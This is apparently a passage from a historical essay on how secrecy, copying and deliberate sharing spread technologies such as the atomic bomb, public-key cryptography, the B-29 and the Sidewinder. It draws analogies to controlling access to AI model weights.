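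The American government then published an outline of how it had made the bomb. It released the Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, shows that Smyth was sending drafts to Robert Oppenheimer in April, before anyone had tested a bomb. The published version covered uranium enrichment, reactors and the production of plutonium in general terms, but left out how the plutonium bomb worked.

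General Groves wanted the Smyth Report published because many of his scientists would soon leave the project, and he could not expect them all to stay silent. He could then tell them that they were free to discuss what was in it but could be prosecuted for revealing the secrets it left out. In his preface, quoted in von Hippel's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, Groves described the report as all the scientific information that the government could release without "violating the needs of national security". Civilian scientists instead wanted to give citizens the facts they needed to debate the bomb.

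Groves kept the details secret but released the general picture, which he thought anyone could learn from the newspapers. *Restricted Data* explains that some critics thought he had this backwards, because a rival who knew which methods had succeeded would discover the details along the way. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* is more favourable, arguing that the report misled readers by concentrating on physics and largely leaving out the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy that made the bomb difficult to build. Those omissions may have misled the public, but a programme that started building would soon have met the same difficulties and would still have known which methods worked.

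In one case the censors may have drawn attention to a secret by removing it. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence revealing that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted it. In 1948 the physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence, word for word, in the Russian translation, which was supposedly based on the Princeton edition. Ord infers that Soviet readers had compared the two editions line by line and that the deletion had alerted them to the problem's importance.

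They had certainly read the sentence, but they may not have needed to compare the American editions to find it. A reader of Restricted Data checked several copies and found that the 1945 British edition had kept it. Ord thinks the report as a whole gave the Soviet Union little new information, because its spies had already supplied much of it. The report would have been far more useful to a country without spies.

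### Working from published sources

In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to show how much an outsider could deduce from the Smyth Report and older scientific papers. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that they had spent the war on radar, had no access to the bomb project and were not experts in the subjects they studied. They still worked out the basic principle of the Nagasaki bomb, which the government kept classified until 1951. When an official accused them of seeing secret reports, their leader replied that one suspicious figure had come from the New York Times and the suspicious word was in an ordinary dictionary.

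Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that a request to delete a particular passage would confirm that it was correct, so he advised the government not to comment. Groves insisted on removing the section anyway, and the book came out in 1948 without it. By then the Soviet Union had possessed a detailed description of the bomb for about three years.

William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked at Los Alamos, suspected that the Pennsylvania group had tested its guesses on former colleagues of his and watched how they reacted. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, took precautions against this in the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from spring 1964 to April 1967. The experiment, named for the unknown next country to get the bomb, tested whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone.

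The National Security Archive, which published newly declassified records of the experiment in 2025, describes how it worked. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the design, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had recently finished doctorates in physics, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) reports that they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could use published literature and the laboratory's unclassified computing help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that a surprised expression couldn't give away an answer.

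The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. The team chose the harder of two types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and might have finished much sooner with the other. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

Nobody built the bomb, but experienced weapons designers judged the design on paper. Dobson recalled one of them, James Frank, telling him that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The State Department called the design "workable" when announcing a briefing on the experiment.

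The result is good evidence that secrecy could not keep the basic design from a competent group for long, though conditions favoured the physicists. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American doctoral graduates. They also had twenty years of postwar literature and, as they pointed out, knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Their report mentions possible security leaks at the laboratory and in print, but the censors removed the details, so outsiders can't tell how much any leaks helped.

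The experiment did not test whether a country could produce the nuclear material, because its rules let the physicists assume a supply. The laboratory estimated that producing the plutonium would be the main expense. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and other Chicago scientists had already warned during the war that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that many countries could build one if they had the material.

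### Public-key cryptography

A cipher needs no rare material, so its history is a better guide to how long secrecy alone can protect an idea. Older ciphers require the sender and receiver to share a secret key, which someone has to deliver safely. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps private another that decrypts it. This requires a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo without extra information. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible.

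Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis had the general idea in 1969 but couldn't find a calculation that would make it work. Clifford Cocks, a young recruit, found one in November 1973, as *Non-secret encryption* recounts, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. American academics then published the same ideas.

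| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography in general | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| System using prime numbers (RSA) | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 4 years |
| Agreeing a secret key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know of the British work, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, an American government profile. GCHQ disclosed it only in 1997. The evidence that GCHQ came first is from its own files, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts the claim, and Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* says experts consider it valid.

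GCHQ kept Clifford Cocks's 1973 discovery of the cipher now called RSA secret for 24 years, but researchers at MIT discovered it independently after about four. They had no stolen papers, no captured device and no public demonstration that such a cipher was possible, so better security would not have prolonged GCHQ's monopoly.

The open researchers also moved faster once they had the general idea, reaching RSA in about a year, while GCHQ had needed almost four years to get from Ellis's paper to Cocks's solution. One comparison proves little, but many more people could work on a published problem than on a classified one. This fits what many Manhattan Project scientists argued after the war, that secrecy would slow a rival slightly and harm American science a great deal.

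GCHQ's case may not be typical, because historians learn about secret inventions mainly when their holders reveal them. An agency has a reason to keep quiet about a discovery that nobody else has made. Counting any such discoveries would make secrecy look more effective than it does in GCHQ's case.

### What secrecy can still protect

Szilard's campaign for secrecy finally worked in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and helped persuade other physicists to withhold theirs. By the summer, a committee of American scientists was screening papers on fission before journals printed them. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, notes that people cite him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and reduced the risk.

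One withheld result was Fermi's finding that graphite would work in a reactor, which could have corrected German physicists' mistake about graphite. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Soviet physicists published a correct result in an American journal that same year, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed it noticed. A paper by Fermi would probably have attracted more attention. The Germans were unlikely to find the answer themselves because they thought they already had it, so secrecy may protect a correction to a rival's mistake better than it protects a new idea.

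The idea of using plutonium in a bomb was much easier to work out. American physicists had it in May 1940 and kept it secret, but German physicists had it by July and British physicists by early 1941. Soviet physicists learned it only in 1943, from spies. A related American paper had been available since June 1940, but the Soviet physicists found it only after the spies had shown them what to look for. Secrecy therefore gave the United States a lead of two months over Germany and almost three years over the Soviet Union.

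The secrecy itself also gave Soviet scientists a clue. In 1940 they noticed that well-known American physicists and chemists had stopped publishing in journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

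## Soviet copying of captured and interned Western weapons

Weapons in military use sometimes land or crash in a rival's territory, and the Soviet Union obtained many American weapons this way. It put copies of two into service in large numbers. At least two other attempts at copying never produced a finished aircraft.

| American original | How the Soviet Union got it | Soviet copy | Time from acquisition to service |
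|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | Emergency landings, 1944 | Tu-4 | about 5 years |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | From China, late 1958 | K-13 | about 2 years |
| U-2 spy plane | Shot down, May 1960 | S-13 | cancelled in 1962 |
| D-21 reconnaissance drone | Crashed, late 1960s | Voron | never built |

### How the B-29 became the Tu-4

In the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft but only about 32 usable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type. The United States had refused to supply its own heavy bombers under Lend-Lease. The best of these was the B-29 Superfortress, whose programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

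On 29 July 1944, a B-29 in trouble after a raid on Manchuria landed near Vladivostok. Its captain expected the Soviets to repair and refuel it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* But the Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan and feared provoking it, so the Soviets interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more B-29s landed there later that year, and a fourth crashed nearby. Soviet naval pilots learned to fly them using an English dictionary and the manuals they found on board.

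In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already designing. Tupolev was reluctant because he thought his own aircraft could beat the B-29 in range and payload. The figures in FAS's *Tu-4 BULL* partly support him. His design was meant to carry a heavier load further than the copy eventually did, though new aircraft often miss their planned performance. His design was also behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others.

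Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart in a Moscow hangar, kept a second as a reference and used the third for test flights. They measured, weighed and photographed about 105,000 parts and analysed what each was made of. A thousand draftsmen then produced 40,000 detailed drawings.

American manufacturers worked in inches and Soviet ones in millimetres. The B-29's aluminium skin was typically a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, which Soviet mills could not produce, so engineers had to work out how strong each part needed to be and choose a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet. The skin of the Soviet copy, the Tu-4, varied from 0.8 to 1.8 mm, yet the aircraft weighed only about 1% more than the original. Smithsonian magazine says both that Tupolev decided early on not to convert the measurements and that Stalin let him use the metric system. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the draftsmen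 converted every drawing, which fits better with the use of metric sheet.

The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. To avoid chasing so many suppliers himself, Tupolev had each ministry appoint a senior official who had to explain late or faulty parts to Beria. He also filled two floors of his offices with a display of the main components, showing who was responsible for each one and which deadlines the suppliers had met. Many people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and at the busiest times some had only one day off a month. Much of this account comes from Leonid Kerber, who worked beside Tupolev for years and may overstate his skill as a manager.

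The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. That August, three Tu-4s appeared at a Moscow air show, and Western observers assumed they were the interned B-29s until a passenger version also flew past. The display was less impressive than it looked, because the passenger aircraft contained parts from the dismantled B-29.

Flight tests continued until 1949, when the bomber began to enter service in quantity. By 1950 the Soviet Union had nine regiments with 32 Tu-4s each, and it had built 847 by the time production ended in 1952. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, four years and eight months before the Tu-4. More than half of that time had passed when Stalin ordered the copy.

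### What the engineers copied and what they replaced

Soviet engineers copied the B-29 down to a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint, although the popular story that they mindlessly reproduced battle damage on its wings is an exaggeration. Kerber explained that they copied such details to protect themselves, since Beria's police might have treated any visible difference as disobedience.

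Soviet designers departed much more freely from the B-29's design in parts that mattered more. Tupolev let the engine designer Arkadiy Shvetsov use his own engine, which was slightly more powerful than the American one. Soviet factories had for years built engines under licence from Wright, the American company that designed the B-29's engine, so Shvetsov was working from a familiar design. His engine still kept some of the B-29's most demanding components, including the turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. Soviet 23 mm cannon replaced the American machine guns.

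The engineers also copied the gun control system, which used computers to let gunners inside the pressurised cabin aim turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. Many Western observers had thought this was beyond them. Soviet factories could not make large enough tyres, however, so agents bought American ones in the West as war surplus.

Early Tu-4s had engine fires, as the B-29 did. CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, a 2001 report on the Smithsonian's research, mentions the B-29's fires and says that the Soviets copied some of its flaws, but the Tu-4's engine was not a copy of the B-29's. Both bombers more likely had fires because both countries rushed powerful new engines into service. During one Tu-4 engine fire, nine of the 11 crew parachuted out before the fire died down and the pilot landed safely. The Tu-4 also had runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend.

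### Was the copy still competitive?

The Tu-4 was already becoming obsolete when it entered service. It could have reached Chicago or New York on a one-way mission, but it could not bomb the United States and return. The American air force was by then moving on to newer bombers, and B-29 losses in the Korean War showed how vulnerable such aircraft had become to jet fighters. The Soviet air force began replacing the Tu-4 with a jet bomber in 1954.

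Still, for about five years the Tu-4 was far better than any other Soviet bomber. It could reach targets in Europe and Japan, and in October 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. The United States responded with expensive air defences, including the Nike anti-aircraft missile. A slow bomber that might get through with an atomic bomb is still a serious threat, so a copy can be worth having even if it is a generation behind.

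Without the Tu-4, Tupolev would presumably have continued with his own bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine therefore probably goes too far in claiming that the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons for many years without the Tu-4. Copying seems to have saved the most time on equipment his design lacked, such as radar, bombsights and electronics. Nobody can say how long Soviet industry would have taken to develop these alone.

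The project also gave Soviet industry experience with new alloys, plastics and electronics, and taught thousands of factory workers new skills. Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's way of managing suppliers in the space programme. Tupolev's bureau later developed the Tu-4 into the Tu-85, which first flew in January 1951. The Tu-85 was more than 50% heavier than the B-29 and had nearly twice the range, but the government cancelled it in favour of a faster aircraft. Copying the B-29 did not stop the bureau from designing its own aircraft, perhaps because Tupolev had been building very large aircraft since the 1930s.

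### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The AIM-9 Sidewinder is an American missile that steers towards the heat of an enemy aircraft's engine. As Young (2021) explains in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, the US Navy's ordnance officials wanted a large, radar-guided missile, but the physicist William McLean and his team at China Lake in California set out to make a simpler one. McLean limited it to the size of an existing 5-inch rocket and built it mostly from parts that were already available. The Sidewinder reached the fleet in July 1956.

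Taiwanese pilots first used Sidewinders in combat in September 1958, against Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait. Young gives the date as 22 September, while other accounts say the 24th. A few days later, according to the usual story, a Sidewinder lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. The Soviet Union heard that China had a Sidewinder and eventually persuaded the Chinese to hand one over.

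The story of the missile in the MiG is plausible but may be oversimplified. In another account, about 2,000 pieces arrived from China in various states of damage, and Soviet engineers first had to sort them. Both accounts could be right if China recovered more than one missile.

A Smithsonian magazine article on the Sidewinder says instead that the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so faithfully that the K-13 had the same part numbers. Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the missile, says the plans came from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for the Soviet Union. Wennerström did pass on information about the Sidewinder, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the missile from China. The part numbers don't show which source the Soviets used, because engineers could have read them off the parts as easily as off a drawing. The missile from China was probably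 the main source, and Wennerström's information may have helped.

The K-13 entered limited service in 1960, about two years after the fighting, and a mass-produced version followed in 1962. The Tu-4 took about four years from Stalin's order to general service. The missile was probably faster to copy mainly because it was simpler. If the Sidewinder had roughly 2,000 parts, the B-29 had about fifty times as many. The missile also needed little from the aircraft that carried it, because the pilot only had to get behind a target and fire.

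A later version of the K-13 shows how much this simplicity helped. In 1962 Soviet designers started work on a radar-guided model, which required a matching radar in the fighter. They first launched it in 1963, but it did not enter service until 1967, when the radar was ready.

China had the Sidewinder before the Soviet Union did, but it did not successfully test its own version until 1967, even though the Soviet Union had given it the technology for the K-13 in 1962. Soviet engineers already had a missile industry to build on, while China was still creating one. Politics also disrupted Chinese weapons programmes in those years, which limits the comparison.

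The K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, was fairly competitive. NATO forces later captured some K-13s and found that the two missiles' parts were interchangeable. But the Sidewinder had weaknesses that did not show in its first battles. About 60% hit their targets in tests and in the 1958 fighting over the Taiwan Strait. Over North Vietnam, the rate fell to 10–15% by 1968, because the missiles often homed in on other sources of heat and American crews fired them in the wrong conditions. A copier who judged the Sidewinder by its 1958 results would have expected far too much of it.

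### Two copies that never entered service

In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2, a spy plane designed to fly too high for Soviet defences to reach. Large pieces survived, and within two months the Soviet government had ordered engineers to copy the aircraft and its engine. In August it ordered five copies, called the S-13, and workers completed the first fuselage the following April.

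The Soviet government cancelled the S-13, its copy of a U-2 it had shot down, in May 1962, before finishing any. It had concluded that both sides could now shoot down slow aircraft even at high altitude, and that satellites would be better for long-term surveillance. The project still taught Soviet engineers about alloys and manufacturing methods that they used in later aircraft.

At the end of the 1960s, a D-21, a fast American reconnaissance drone, failed to turn back after a flight over China and crashed in the Soviet Union. Tupolev's bureau studied the wreckage and designed a similar drone called Voron, or Raven, but never built it. The United States soon abandoned the D-21 as well. The Soviet Union also needed such a drone less than it had once needed a heavy bomber, because it had had a supersonic Tupolev reconnaissance drone in service since 1964.

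Historians have probably missed other failed copies, so the success of the Tu-4 and the K-13 makes copying look more reliable than it was.

### What made copying possible

The Soviet Union had unusually good examples of the B-29 to copy. Three could fly, so engineers could dismantle one and check their work against the others. The U-2 and the D-21 were wrecks. The first fuselage of the S-13, the Soviet copy of the U-2, was still ready within eleven months of the crash, so the wreck's poor condition was not why the project ended.

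The copier also needs an industry nearly as advanced as the original maker's. Soviet factories could build most of a B-29 because they already mass-produced aircraft and knew American engines well. Having an example did not help where they lacked experience, as with the tyres. Complexity is less of an obstacle if the government is willing to commit enough resources. The B-29 was among the most complicated machines of its time, and Stalin got a copy by putting hundreds of factories to work on it, a priority he could have given to few projects at once.

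Finally, the design must still be useful when the copy is ready. Heat-seeking missiles changed gradually, so Soviet designers could keep improving the K-13 much as the Americans improved the Sidewinder. Bombers changed faster, and the Tu-4 was useful for only a few years. The S-13 was no longer needed by the time one could have flown. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

### What an object does not reveal

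Chemists can find out what a part is made of, but this may not tell them how to make it. Soviet engineers could examine the Sidewinder's rocket fuel, for example, but Soviet industry could not produce a similar mixture and had to use an inferior substitute. Copiers also cannot tell from the finished object which experiments its makers discarded, so they may repeat them.

An object also doesn't show why its designers made their choices. An engineer looking at a sheet of aluminium a sixteenth of an inch thick cannot tell whether the part needs exactly that thickness or whether it was just a standard American size. Tupolev's engineers had to repeat many of the strength calculations to find out. Stalin's demand for an exact copy made sense partly because people who don't know why a part has its shape can't safely change it. The weights of an AI model similarly don't show how the developers trained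 the model or how to train a better one.

A rival who captured a Sidewinder missile would still have had to learn how to use it. In 1972 American air force crews over North Vietnam struggled to score hits with more than 10% of the Sidewinders they fired, even with an improved model. Navy crews flying the same type of fighter did far better, partly because their version of the missile was more reliable and partly because the navy had set up a school to teach pilots when to fire it.

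Information about a weapon can also help someone who doesn't intend to copy it. Young writes that North Vietnamese pilots knew the Sidewinder's full specifications from Soviet espionage. When they saw the signs of a launch, they turned their nimble MiG-17s more sharply than the missile could follow.

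## Technology that governments handed over

Britain sold the Soviet Union 55 modern jet engines. Other technologies also spread because the governments that held them chose to share them. The table lists the main cases and the usual explanation for each.

| Supplier and recipient | Period | What changed hands | Main motive | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain to the United States | 1940 | A key radar component | Access to American factories | American mass production for both countries |
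| Britain to the Soviet Union | 1946–48 | 55 jet engines | Money, trade and good relations | Copies in Soviet fighters by 1949 |
| Soviet Union to China | 1957–60 | Parts for nuclear plants, training | Strengthening an ally against the United States | First test in 1964 |
| United States to Britain | From 1958 | Nuclear weapon designs and materials | Competition with the Soviet Union | Lasting nuclear partnership |
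| France to Israel | 1959–65 | Reactor, plutonium plant, weapon design | Shared hostility to Egypt | First weapon by 1967 |
| China to Pakistan | 1981–86 | Enriched uranium, enrichment technology, weapon design | Shared rivalry with India | First weapon by about 1990 |

### Britain's jet engines

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent engines and the right to manufacture them. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that the order came with a threat that refusal could damage relations further and end Britain's hopes of buying Soviet timber. Britain was deep in debt, and Clement Attlee's government had offered to sell any air force aircraft to any country that could pay. The Air Ministry saw little danger because Rolls-Royce expected to stay "several steps ahead" of its customers. "How mad we are!" Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, burst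 out at one meeting. He warned that the Soviets might be producing copies in three to five years.

The government refused to sell the manufacturing rights. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for some months, but granted it that autumn under Soviet pressure. According to Hansard (1953), the official record of debates in the British Parliament, 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents went to the Soviet Union between December 1946 and January 1948. The government banned further exports in March 1948. Later that year a minister explained that refusing a licence would have gone against the general export policy of the time (Hansard, 1948).

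Withholding the manufacturing rights gained Britain little, since Soviet engineers could take the engines apart. By October 1949, less than three years after the first delivery, the MiG-15 fighter had reached Soviet squadrons and factories were mass-producing an almost exact copy of the Nene. Bevin's warning had been about right. In the Korean War, the MiG-15 outclassed every American fighter except the F-86. According to Hansard (1951), British experts who examined captured parts in 1951 confirmed that the engines were copies of the Nene and found that Soviet engineers had modified some to produce more thrust.

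Duncan Sandys, the supply minister in 1953, told Parliament the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years. His deputy, Austin Low, said the lead had been about five years in 1946 and three or less by 1949. Both men were Conservatives criticising a Labour government's decision, and the lead might have shrunk somewhat without the sale.

George Wigg, a Labour member of Parliament, replied that the Soviet Union had captured German jet prototypes and might have developed those instead. He also said that the real secret was the know-how, which a buyer could not get from the engine. The speed of the copying is strong evidence against his second argument, but the first has some support. In May 1954 large Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with engines of a different type, apparently far more powerful than the latest British airliner engine, so Soviet industry could evidently develop good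 engines of its own. Two years is a plausible estimate of the time saved, which mattered because the Korean War began in 1950.

### Sharing between wartime allies

In September 1940, Britain gave the United States its most valuable radar secret, the cavity magnetron, without asking for anything in return. A mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard brought over the device, which produced short radio waves strong enough for compact, precise radars. British physicists had built the first one only that February. Britain was under air attack and short of factories, so it needed American industry more than it needed a monopoly. Within weeks of the visit, the United States set up a laboratory that designed radars used by both countries.

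Britain also gave the United States its early work on the atomic bomb. Ord recounts that British scientists pointed out a basic flaw in the kind of bomb the Americans were considering, which the American programme had missed for two years, and explained how to avoid it. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered the MAUD report, and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. The two men then pressed the case in Washington. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its wartime programme as in the first three.

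Britain did not share the resulting monopoly for long. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the American government from sharing nuclear weapons information with other countries, including Britain. By 1957 the British had built and tested both a fission bomb and a hydrogen bomb. The first Soviet satellite, in October 1957, alarmed Washington and made allied help look more valuable. In 1958 Congress changed the law, and the two countries agreed to exchange weapon designs and materials. The ban had lasted 12 years and ended only after Britain had shown it could build both weapons without American help.

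The Soviet Union was also an American wartime ally, but a less trusted one, and it did not get everything it requested alongside its Lend-Lease supplies. When it asked for purified uranium, American officials sent an impure sample, perhaps because an outright refusal might have confirmed that the metal was important.

### Nuclear help from ally to ally

Kroenig (2009) argues in *Importing the Bomb* that much of the history of nuclear proliferation is a chain in which states that received help later helped others. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build a bomb. From 1958 it trained Chinese technicians and supplied key parts for a uranium enrichment plant and a plutonium extraction plant. Kroenig attributes this help partly to Soviet fear that the United States would attack China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. That fear may explain why the deliveries continued, but it cannot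 explain the agreement, which was made before the crisis.

The Soviet Union withdrew its help by 1960, as relations with China broke down. This probably slowed China down, but China kept the parts and the trained staff, finished the enrichment plant without Soviet advisers, and used uranium from the plant in its 1964 nuclear test.

France gave Israel even more. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, transferred a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Egypt was a common enemy, and the two countries had invaded it with Britain in 1956. The United States firmly opposed an Israeli bomb but had few ways left to stop one by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the work had gone. According to Kroenig, Israel assembled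 its first weapon by 1967.

From 1981 to 1986 China supplied Pakistan with enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was working, so Pakistan gained from their experience as well as the equipment. By 1987 Pakistan had begun passing nuclear technology to other countries with the help of the scientist A. Q. Khan. Kroenig dates the assembly of Pakistan's own first weapon to 1990, three years later.

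The Soviet Union gave China enrichment technology in 1958 but had no say in whether China would give such technology to Pakistan 23 years later. A government that shares a guarded technology with an ally also trusts that ally's future governments to decide who else gets it.

### Does help make a bomb more likely?

Kroenig tested the effect of what he calls sensitive assistance. This means help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could make such material. His data covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country for each year. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a given factor multiplies the chance that something will happen in a given year. In simplified form:

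$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta A + \gamma Z}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the chance that a country without the bomb acquires it in year $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the baseline chance. $A$ is 1 if the country has ever received sensitive assistance and 0 otherwise. $Z$ stands for other factors, such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Kroenig estimated $\beta$ at 2.093. Since $e^{2.093}$ is about 8.1, assistance multiplied the chance by about eight, an increase of 711%. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

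The estimates are very imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2 to 28 times for the first estimate. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only three, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports that the result held when any one of the three was removed, but became statistically insignificant when any two were.

The effect of help is also hard to separate from the reasons a country received it, because suppliers may choose partners that badly want a bomb and are likely to succeed. To address this, Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries that got no help, and found an even larger effect. But he could match countries only on measurable traits, such as income and rivalries, and a government's determination is hard to measure.

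Kroenig's own cases show that help is often not enough. Of the twelve recipients he lists, three had the bomb by 2000, North Korea first tested one in 2006, and none of the other eight is known to have built one. He counts Egypt, Iraq and Taiwan as recipients in his statistics, but when he discusses individual countries he cites them as states that failed because they got little or no help. In his results, a strong industrial base mattered more than assistance, multiplying the chance of getting a bomb by about 31.

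In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, using statistical tests and case studies of India and Pakistan. He found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially when they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

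Kroenig, by contrast, tested help with building reactors and found that recipients were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. He suggests that these countries may have kept to the bargain in the 1968 nonproliferation treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up weapons.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. He argues that a power programme makes a bomb easier to build but also harder to hide, because intelligence agencies can infiltrate the programme through its foreign purchases and watch its reactors. A country that relies on imported nuclear technology also has more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann's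 work concerns cooperation agreements rather than power programmes, so Miller's findings don't directly refute it. They do suggest that the conditions attached to nuclear help can matter as much as the help itself.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that assistance helps recipients much. According to Kroenig, Montgomery argued in 2005 that states without tacit knowledge from long experience of making weapons would still struggle after receiving help. In a later chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, he argued that assistance can even slow a programme down. A possible reason is that, as Jacques Hymans argues, civil nuclear cooperation can weaken a developing country's weapons capacity by giving its scientists more independence and making it easier for them to move abroad.

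Libya fits Montgomery's view. It obtained enrichment technology and a weapon design from Pakistan but never built a bomb, and it agreed to give up its programme. But a programme that fails with help might also have failed without it. Israel went from a small research reactor to a bomb in about nine years with French help, and that help is unlikely to have slowed it down. Montgomery's argument is more convincing for countries with weak institutions and few experienced engineers than for countries like Israel.

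None of these studies gives a good estimate of the time saved. Kroenig's result concerns the chance of getting a bomb at all, so it can't show whether Soviet help brought China's test forward by two years or ten. Estimating that would require detailed records of which tasks Chinese engineers could have done alone and how long those tasks would have taken.

### Why governments share, and why they change their minds

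In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig argues that governments give sensitive nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons, and rejects the common view that they do it because they need the money. The spread of nuclear weapons threatens powerful states most, because it limits their freedom to intervene abroad. A state is therefore more likely to help if it is weak relative to the recipient, if the two have a common enemy, and if it can resist pressure from the superpowers. France and China fit this pattern reasonably well. Britain's sale of jet engines does not, because Britain wanted money and timber, and the buyer was the country it had most reason to fear.

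On this theory, a superpower that controlled a scientific AI would be reluctant to share it, and a weaker ally with a copy would be more willing to pass it on. Disputes between the United States and Britain over jet engines in the early 1950s show how such an ally might behave. Britain wanted to export its Comet airliner with a new engine, the Avon. The United States objected that the Soviet Union might get hold of an engine, and claimed a say because Americans had helped develop it. British ministers unanimously rejected an American veto but offered safeguards, such as having British technicians do all scheduled maintenance in British territory for an engine's first 18 months. They considered chaining spare engines to the floor but decided this was excessive. American officials also had a commercial motive for objecting, because their own aircraft makers wanted time to catch up with Britain.

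Governments have also reversed their decisions quickly. Attlee's government withheld the jet engines in the summer of 1946, released them that autumn and banned further exports 18 months later. The Soviet Union's nuclear help to China lasted about three years. A custodian could guard a scientific AI well for years and then have to hand it over because its government needed an ally. The custodian's owners might also change their minds and sell it, since Rolls-Royce, a private company, was content to sell its engines.

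American policy on nuclear weapons could change again. For *Friendly Proliferation* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed 42 American experts about the idea that the United States might permit or even help some allies to get the bomb. Forty said that people in their circles often discussed it. Twenty-one opposed the idea, but 19 said that attitudes to it were more favourable than five or ten years earlier. Dalton (2026) finds similar interest among some officials and politicians in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw.

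This is still only a debate. The people CSIS interviewed worked at think tanks and universities, and those who knew most about nuclear weapons tended to be the most opposed. Elbridge Colby argued before taking office that nonproliferation should not always come first, but as a senior Pentagon official he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" the spread of nuclear weapons. Still, the United States has helped an ally's nuclear programme before, secretly giving France technical assistance in the 1970s.

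The United States can influence its allies partly because they depend on it for protection, so helping an ally get the bomb weakens that influence. An ally that received the weights of a scientific AI and had enough chips to run them would similarly depend less on its supplier. A custodian that kept the weights and let the ally's scientists submit questions would retain more control, because it could refuse a question or withdraw access later. It might also ask the ally to promise not to build a rival system, much as the nonproliferation treaty offered reactors to countries that promised not to build the bomb. But an ally that feared losing access in a crisis would have a strong reason to want its own copy.

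## Scientists, engineers and defectors who carried technology with them

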